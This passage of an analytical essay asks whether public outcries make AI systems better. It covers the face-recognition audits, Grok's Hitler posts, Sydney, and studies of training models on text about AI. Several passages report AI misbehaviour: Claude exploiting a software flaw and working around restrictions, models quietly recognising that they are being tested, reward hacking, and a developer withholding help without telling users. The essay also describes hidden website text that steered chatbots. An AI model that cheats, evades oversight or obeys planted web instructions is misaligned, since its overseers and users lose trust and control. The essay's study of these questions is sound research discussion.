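*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs and added two companies the first audit had not covered, Amazon and the smaller Kairos. Among the three companies named in the first audit, the gap between groups had fallen to 1.5 points for Microsoft, 3.6 for Face++ and 16.7 for IBM. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had dropped by between 17.7 and 30.4 points. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, while neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men. These two products therefore performed about as the three named companies' products had in the first audit.

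This is good evidence that naming a company can lead it to fix the fault, particularly since IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. It isn't proof, because nobody had run the test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and they might have been improving too, from a worse starting point. Raji and Buolamwini also didn't choose the companies at random, and they included Kairos partly because its chief executive had responded publicly to the first audit. If the publicity had already led Kairos to improve, the comparison would understate the effect of being named.

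The audit also gave engineers more useful information than an outcry usually does. It included an error rate for each group and enough detail for a company to rebuild the test. A company could use the test to measure its progress, but it could also tune its product to the test's photographs.

The improvement did not extend to face analysis in general. In 2019, US government researchers tested 189 algorithms that judge whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) notes that later studies found similar disparities in software that recognises faces or estimates age and emotion. In June 2020, during the US protests over racial equality, IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the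 technology to police, at least temporarily.

Later tests are hard to compare with the 2018 one because they used other photographs and often other tasks. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) tested how well products matched and identified faces. Amazon's and Face++'s products were right more than 97.3% of the time and made too few errors to measure any difference between groups. Microsoft's product was right 93.3% of the time when matching faces and 82.9% when identifying them, and it did better on questions about men. Microsoft had almost closed the gap in its gender classifier, but four years later it was behind Amazon on a related task.

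*My Kind of Woman* (2024) tested gender classification again and found Amazon's product consistently accurate, though noticeably less accurate for Asian women in photographs classed as unattractive. Amazon may have improved because *Actionable Auditing* had publicly criticised it, or because the whole industry was improving. Once a study has named the comparison company, later researchers can no longer use that company to show what happens without criticism.

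### Why scandals are a poor measure of improvement

Nobody has run the same set of requests through Sydney or Grok before and after an outcry, with a rival chatbot for comparison. Instead, we mostly have a count of later scandals, which can mislead in several ways.

We can't know what xAI would have done if nobody had complained when Grok praised Hitler. Scandals also tend to break when a chatbot is at its worst, so some of the improvement that follows would happen anyway, just as a patient who sees a doctor on the worst day of a cold will probably feel better within days even without treatment.

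The chatbot and its users also keep changing. xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 the day after the Hitler posts, so comparing July with August partly means comparing two models. Users who enjoyed provoking Grok may find new methods or get bored, and either would change the number of bad replies even if the model stayed the same.

Public attention changes even faster. Suppose a chatbot answers a million provocative messages a month and gives a vile reply to one in 10,000. If users post 5% of those 100 vile replies, the public sees five. After a scandal, the company halves the rate of vile replies, but users now post 40% of the remaining 50, so the public sees 20 and concludes that things are getting worse. A year later, the rate is back to one in 10,000, but hardly anyone is interested and users post only 2% of the 100 vile replies. The public sees two, and the problem looks solved.

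A scandal can also affect how people interpret ordinary mistakes. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it disclosed that it would limit the model's help with some AI development work without telling users when it did so. It backed down after researchers objected. In November 2026, after the release of Fable 5.2, users began claiming that Claude was silently sabotaging their projects. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) offers another explanation, that users can mistake a model's initiative for sabotage. Anthropic had also said openly that it had held back Fable 5.2's skills in some areas of AI research. Without the earlier scandal, many of these users would probably have reported a bug instead of alleging sabotage.

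Companies' own figures, even when accurate, are not enough to establish how well a fix worked. After *Gender Shades*, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, whereas Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer.

A company may also have good reasons for saying little. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude had exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, at their request and to avoid exposing their weaknesses, and gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have. It deserves some credit for publishing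 the cases at all, but outsiders have to take its word that they had "minimal real-world impact".

A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues translated the model's internal activity into text and found cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). A test of a repair therefore has to look like ordinary use.

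### A test with unseen prompts and a rival

A better test would have to start before the scandal. Since nobody knows which chatbot will cause the next one, researchers would need to ask several chatbots the same questions every few months and save the answers. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, lists a compelling baseline as part of a good audit. It also warns of p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one with a striking result. To avoid this, researchers should decide how to score the answers before seeing them.

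When a scandal breaks, the researchers would test the chatbot with the prompts that caused it and with a second, unpublished set. The unpublished prompts should test for the same fault in other forms. For Grok's Holocaust denial, they might include a question in another language, a pamphlet to summarise and a hostile thread to join. If the company has fixed only the publicised failures, the chatbot will do much better on the prompts that caused the scandal than on the unpublished ones.

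The rival chatbot shows how much would have changed without the scandal. Suppose the criticised chatbot gave hateful answers to 12% of the unseen prompts before the scandal and 5% afterwards, while a rival that nobody had criticised went from 10% to 8%. The criticised chatbot improved by 7 points and the rival by 2, so we would attribute 5 of the 7 points to the scandal. If the criticised chatbot had also gone from 40% to 1% on the famous prompts, most of the company's work would have gone into those prompts.

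The researchers would need a lot of prompts. With 1,000 for each chatbot in each round, the estimate of 5 points would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. With 100, the margin would be about 11 points, which is too imprecise to be useful. Each of Reuters' two rounds of tests on Grok's images used only about 50 prompts. Repeating the test months later would show whether the repair had lasted.

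The ADL's 2025 comparison of six models could serve as a baseline for measuring changes in Grok, if the ADL kept some of its questions private and asked them again. The baseline would be imperfect because the ADL published scores for all six models, so there is no uncriticised rival to compare Grok with.

Rivals may also react to another company's scandal, as American factories did when the government publicised a neighbour's safety violations. If a rival improves in response, the comparison will understate how much good the scandal did. The test also can't separate the effect of public anger from the effects of the regulators, lawsuits and business partners that often follow it. Separating them would take many scandals, including some in which the public was furious but no official got involved.

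## Can an outcry change later models directly?

An outcry leaves a lot of text on the web, including the offending posts, screenshots, news stories and jokes. A chatbot with a search tool can find this text while it answers a question, and developers train later models on text collected from the web. Either way, an outcry can change what a chatbot writes even if nobody at the company decides how to respond.

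### Grok looks up its surname

On 13 July 2025, five days after Grok's antisemitic posts, the prompt engineer Riley Goodside showed that Grok 4 Heavy gave its surname as "Hitler". Tech Edition's *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler* (2025) reproduced the exchange.

xAI explained the answer on 15 July in a statement that Willison quotes. Grok has no surname, so when someone asked for one, it searched the internet. It found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler", and repeated the name. This is believable, because xAI released Grok 4 the day after the posts, too late to have trained it on them. Grok 4 almost certainly picked up the name from something it read while answering. Patrick Hall, the data ethics lecturer, had told NPR that chatbots with live access to the internet carry more risk.

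xAI fixed this by changing the prompt. When a question concerns Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences, the new text tells Grok that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted", that it should trust its own knowledge, and that it should avoid searching. xAI later added the words "even when asked".

The change deals with the meme, but it also tells Grok to distrust accurate reports about its own conduct. Someone who asks Grok whether it really praised Hitler needs the sources that xAI told it to ignore. The instruction also relies on Grok's own knowledge being free of the meme. That was true of a model trained before July 2025, but a later Grok trained on the web will probably have learned the meme.

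### Sydney, Kevin Roose and the anecdotes

The columnist Kevin Roose, to whom Sydney had declared its love in 2023, thought that training on such coverage had turned other chatbots against him. In *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (The New York Times, 2024), he wrote that readers had for months been sending him screenshots of chatbots that seemed hostile when his name came up. One user asked a version of Meta's Llama 3, which had no connection to Bing, "How do you feel about Kevin Roose these days?" It produced a rant several paragraphs long that ended "I hate Kevin Roose."

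Roose's theory was that the models had learned to associate his name with the demise of Sydney, a prominent chatbot, and so treated him as a threat. The web developer Bjarnason thought that plenty of people on the internet dislike Roose and the chatbots were echoing them. Both accounts have the models learning from text about Roose, but only Roose's requires them to respond to him as a threat because of what happened to Sydney. The screenshots don't show which account is right, because readers had little reason to send him polite replies and the question to Llama invited it to express a feeling. A better test would have been to ask the same models, with web search turned off, about other columnists whom people criticise as much but who never wrote about Sydney.

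Roose then tried to improve his reputation. According to The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled by invisible text on websites*, experts advised him to put favourable information on sites that AI systems often use. He also added invisible white text and coded instructions to his own website, telling AI models to portray him well. Chatbots began praising him within days. No developer retrains and releases a model that quickly because of one man's website, so the chatbots probably found the new text through search. His experiment is good evidence that web pages can steer a chatbot's answers, but it doesn't show whether training on the Sydney story had caused the hostility.

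There is better evidence that later models have learned about Sydney. For *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, Milička and Bednářová (2026) had 12 models from five companies write 4,536 animal fables, many of them about relations between people and AI. Each model wrote a third of its fables with no system prompt, a third with Bing's original prompt, and a third with only the words "You are Sydney". With that short prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in the repetitive, parallel sentences Sydney was known for. They attribute this to Sydney's texts in the training data, which is likely, though children's stories are often repetitive anyway and they did not measure the difference. With the original Bing prompt, the same model replied that it was Claude and not Sydney, then wrote the fable.

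This evidence concerns what a model writes when someone asks for Sydney. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern collected reports of Sydney-like behaviour that users had not asked for by name. The most striking came from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had not yet trained to act as an assistant. Gwern predicted that the persona would persist in other companies' models but would take so much prompting to bring out that people would blame the prompt. That may be right, but it makes the claim that the persona persists hard to refute. The behaviour of Microsoft's Copilot, another of the examples, is also weak evidence that models learned the persona from coverage, since users could still reach the original model through Copilot.

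The clearest documented case of published text changing a later model involved a research paper rather than a scandal. While testing an early version of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found that it sometimes behaved as though it worked for Jones Foods, an invented chicken company. Asked "How are you?", it first wrote a reminder to dismiss concerns about animal welfare. Anthropic traced this to about 150,000 transcripts from one of its own experiments on deceptive AI. The transcripts had entered the training data without the instructions that explained the fictional setting. After several small experiments, Anthropic judged it very unlikely that they had affected the model's behaviour more widely. The model was unusually likely to imitate these transcripts because there were so many of them and their format resembled the one Anthropic used later in training, neither of which is true of news stories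 about Grok.

### Training models on different accounts of AI

Several research groups have tested the effect directly by training similar models on different text about AI. In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues published *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a study of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They generated one set of documents describing a Claude that often did this and another describing a Claude that never did. The documents discussed the behaviour but contained no examples of it.

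Anthropic's small Haiku model initially hacked 4.1% of the test tasks, compared with 7.2% after training on documents about a cheating Claude and 2.9% after training on documents about an honest one. So training on descriptions of Claude's behavior was enough to change it. However, Hu and colleagues used 150 million tokens of documents about the cheating Claude and 92 million about the honest one, and the effects didn't appear in every model they tried. Further training that was more realistic then removed nearly all of the most harmful effects, such as deception, and weakened the rest.

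Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models from scratch, which let them control the text used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (another name for weights), far fewer than the leading chatbots have, and each was trained on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, the researchers added about 5.5 billion tokens, roughly 1% of the total, of generated stories, articles and papers in which AIs behaved badly or well.

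The models then answered 4,174 questions in which an AI had to choose between a good action and a tempting bad one, such as deceiving its developers. The generated documents covered scenarios like those in 2,671 of the questions. The rest were on topics the documents did not cover.

| Text about AI in training | Bad choices, topics covered | Bad choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
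| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues found that extra stories of bad AIs had a small effect that did not spread to other topics, which is less alarming than their phrase "self-fulfilling misalignment" might suggest. Examples of good AIs helped by far the most. Removing text about AI also helped, and had a larger effect than the extra stories, but the filter took out most discussion of AI, hostile or not, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the loss of criticism.

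After further training to make the models helpful and safe, the model trained on extra stories of bad AIs made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that was trained on many examples of it. The model trained on good examples also kept its advantage after the further training. With a system prompt asking for good behaviour, it made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

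Tice and colleagues tested small models on two-option questions and could afford only one training run for each condition. The questions were mostly about deception and seeking power, so a model that answers them well might still insult people.

### Does condemnation teach the rule or the behaviour?

Coverage of a scandal usually reports what a chatbot did and condemns it. A model trained on this coverage might learn, for example, that praising Hitler is wrong, or that it is the kind of thing chatbots do. Neither Tice's group nor Hu's varied the condemnation separately from the report, so their results don't distinguish between these two possibilities.

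Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, varied how bad examples were presented in training, though the examples were computer code. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote insecure code 16.7% of the time before extra training. The rate rose to 83.3% after training on insecure code presented as correct, and was still 76.7% after training on insecure code with labels such as "DO NOT USE", when the model also copied the warnings. Training on prose that described the weaknesses without including the code raised the rate only to 33.3%.

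These four rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, so each may be based on as few as 30 answers. If so, the rise from 16.7% to 33.3% could easily be chance, but the rise to 76.7% could not. The finding that a warning barely helps is therefore fairly convincing for a small model writing code. But larger models may be better at using a warning, and moral condemnation may not work like a label on a program.

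A prohibition can backfire when a model keeps breaking it. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic experiment in which models learned to cheat on their training tasks. Strict instructions not to cheat made the models more likely to misbehave in other ways, so Anthropic tried telling them during training that cheating was allowed. Plausibly, a model that cheats against orders learns to be disobedient in general. A model that reads about Grok's misconduct is in a different situation, because it isn't being rewarded for copying it.

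Some researchers assume that training a model on examples of chatbots behaving badly can be harmful even when the text condemns the behavior. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used generated documents to teach a model the rules that ChatGPT is supposed to follow. A filter allowed documents that criticized ChatGPT but rejected any in which ChatGPT had broken the rules, even if the writer called this a failure. Most news stories about Tay, Sydney or Grok would fail that check. The filter was a precaution, though, and is not evidence that such documents do harm.

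A model can also state a rule without following it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on documents about an invented shipping business, where dispatchers followed a charter of fair principles instead of simply seeking profit. They then fine-tuned one of the larger models on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and profit recommended the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of those training decisions with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%, yet the model endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. This is another reason not to judge a repair to Grok by asking for its opinion of Hitler.

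On balance, the evidence suggests that a writer's disapproval shapes a model less than the reported behaviour does. It doesn't follow that outcries are making chatbots worse, because the measured effect of bad examples is modest and the developer's later training usually outweighs it. To settle the question, researchers would need to train identical models on coverage of the same scandal with and without the condemnation, then test them on similar provocations.

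### Filtering, adding and rewriting

Developers can remove the coverage from their training data. Anthropic now puts a machine-readable marker in the transcripts it publishes so developers can exclude them, but newspapers and X users don't mark their screenshots. Tice and colleagues used a list of banned terms instead, which flagged more than 9% of their pretraining text. A developer that removed that much would also lose useful material, and its chatbot might know little about AI.

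Adding good examples worked better in the same study and did not require filtering. The examples often showed an AI considering a bad action and rejecting it, which filtering would remove. Developers also don't have to retrain a model from scratch to use them. When Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens of good examples only in the last 1% of training before the safety stage, the finished model made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout. The extra documents lowered average scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. The results of Baines and colleagues suggest that a few conflicting examples later in training could undo the benefit. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* also reports improvements from stories of well-behaved AIs, but in combination with other training.

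Developers can also alter training text instead of removing it or adding more. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an earlier project, SafeLM, which rewrote unsafe documents as safer ones, added material on moral education and tagged harmful passages. A developer could similarly keep the facts in coverage of a scandal but add what the chatbot should have written. If a model already has a fault, targeted training can help. Anthropic largely removed the Jones Foods behaviour by training Claude on the same prompts paired with an older model's normal replies.

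After Hu and colleagues published their results, *Consider keeping your threat models private* advised people to limit public discussion of highly novel or catastrophic AI threats, while supporting open discussion otherwise. An ordinary outcry seems to add too little text to training data to give critics of chatbots much reason to write less. Suppose a scandal produces 20,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each, and a developer trains its next model on 10 trillion tokens. The coverage is then 0.0002% of the training text, whereas Tice and colleagues needed about 1% to raise bad choices by 6 points. They don't know whether the share or the absolute amount matters more, so the comparison is rough. Even in absolute terms, though, the 500 million tokens of good examples they added at the end of training would be 25 times the scandal's coverage.
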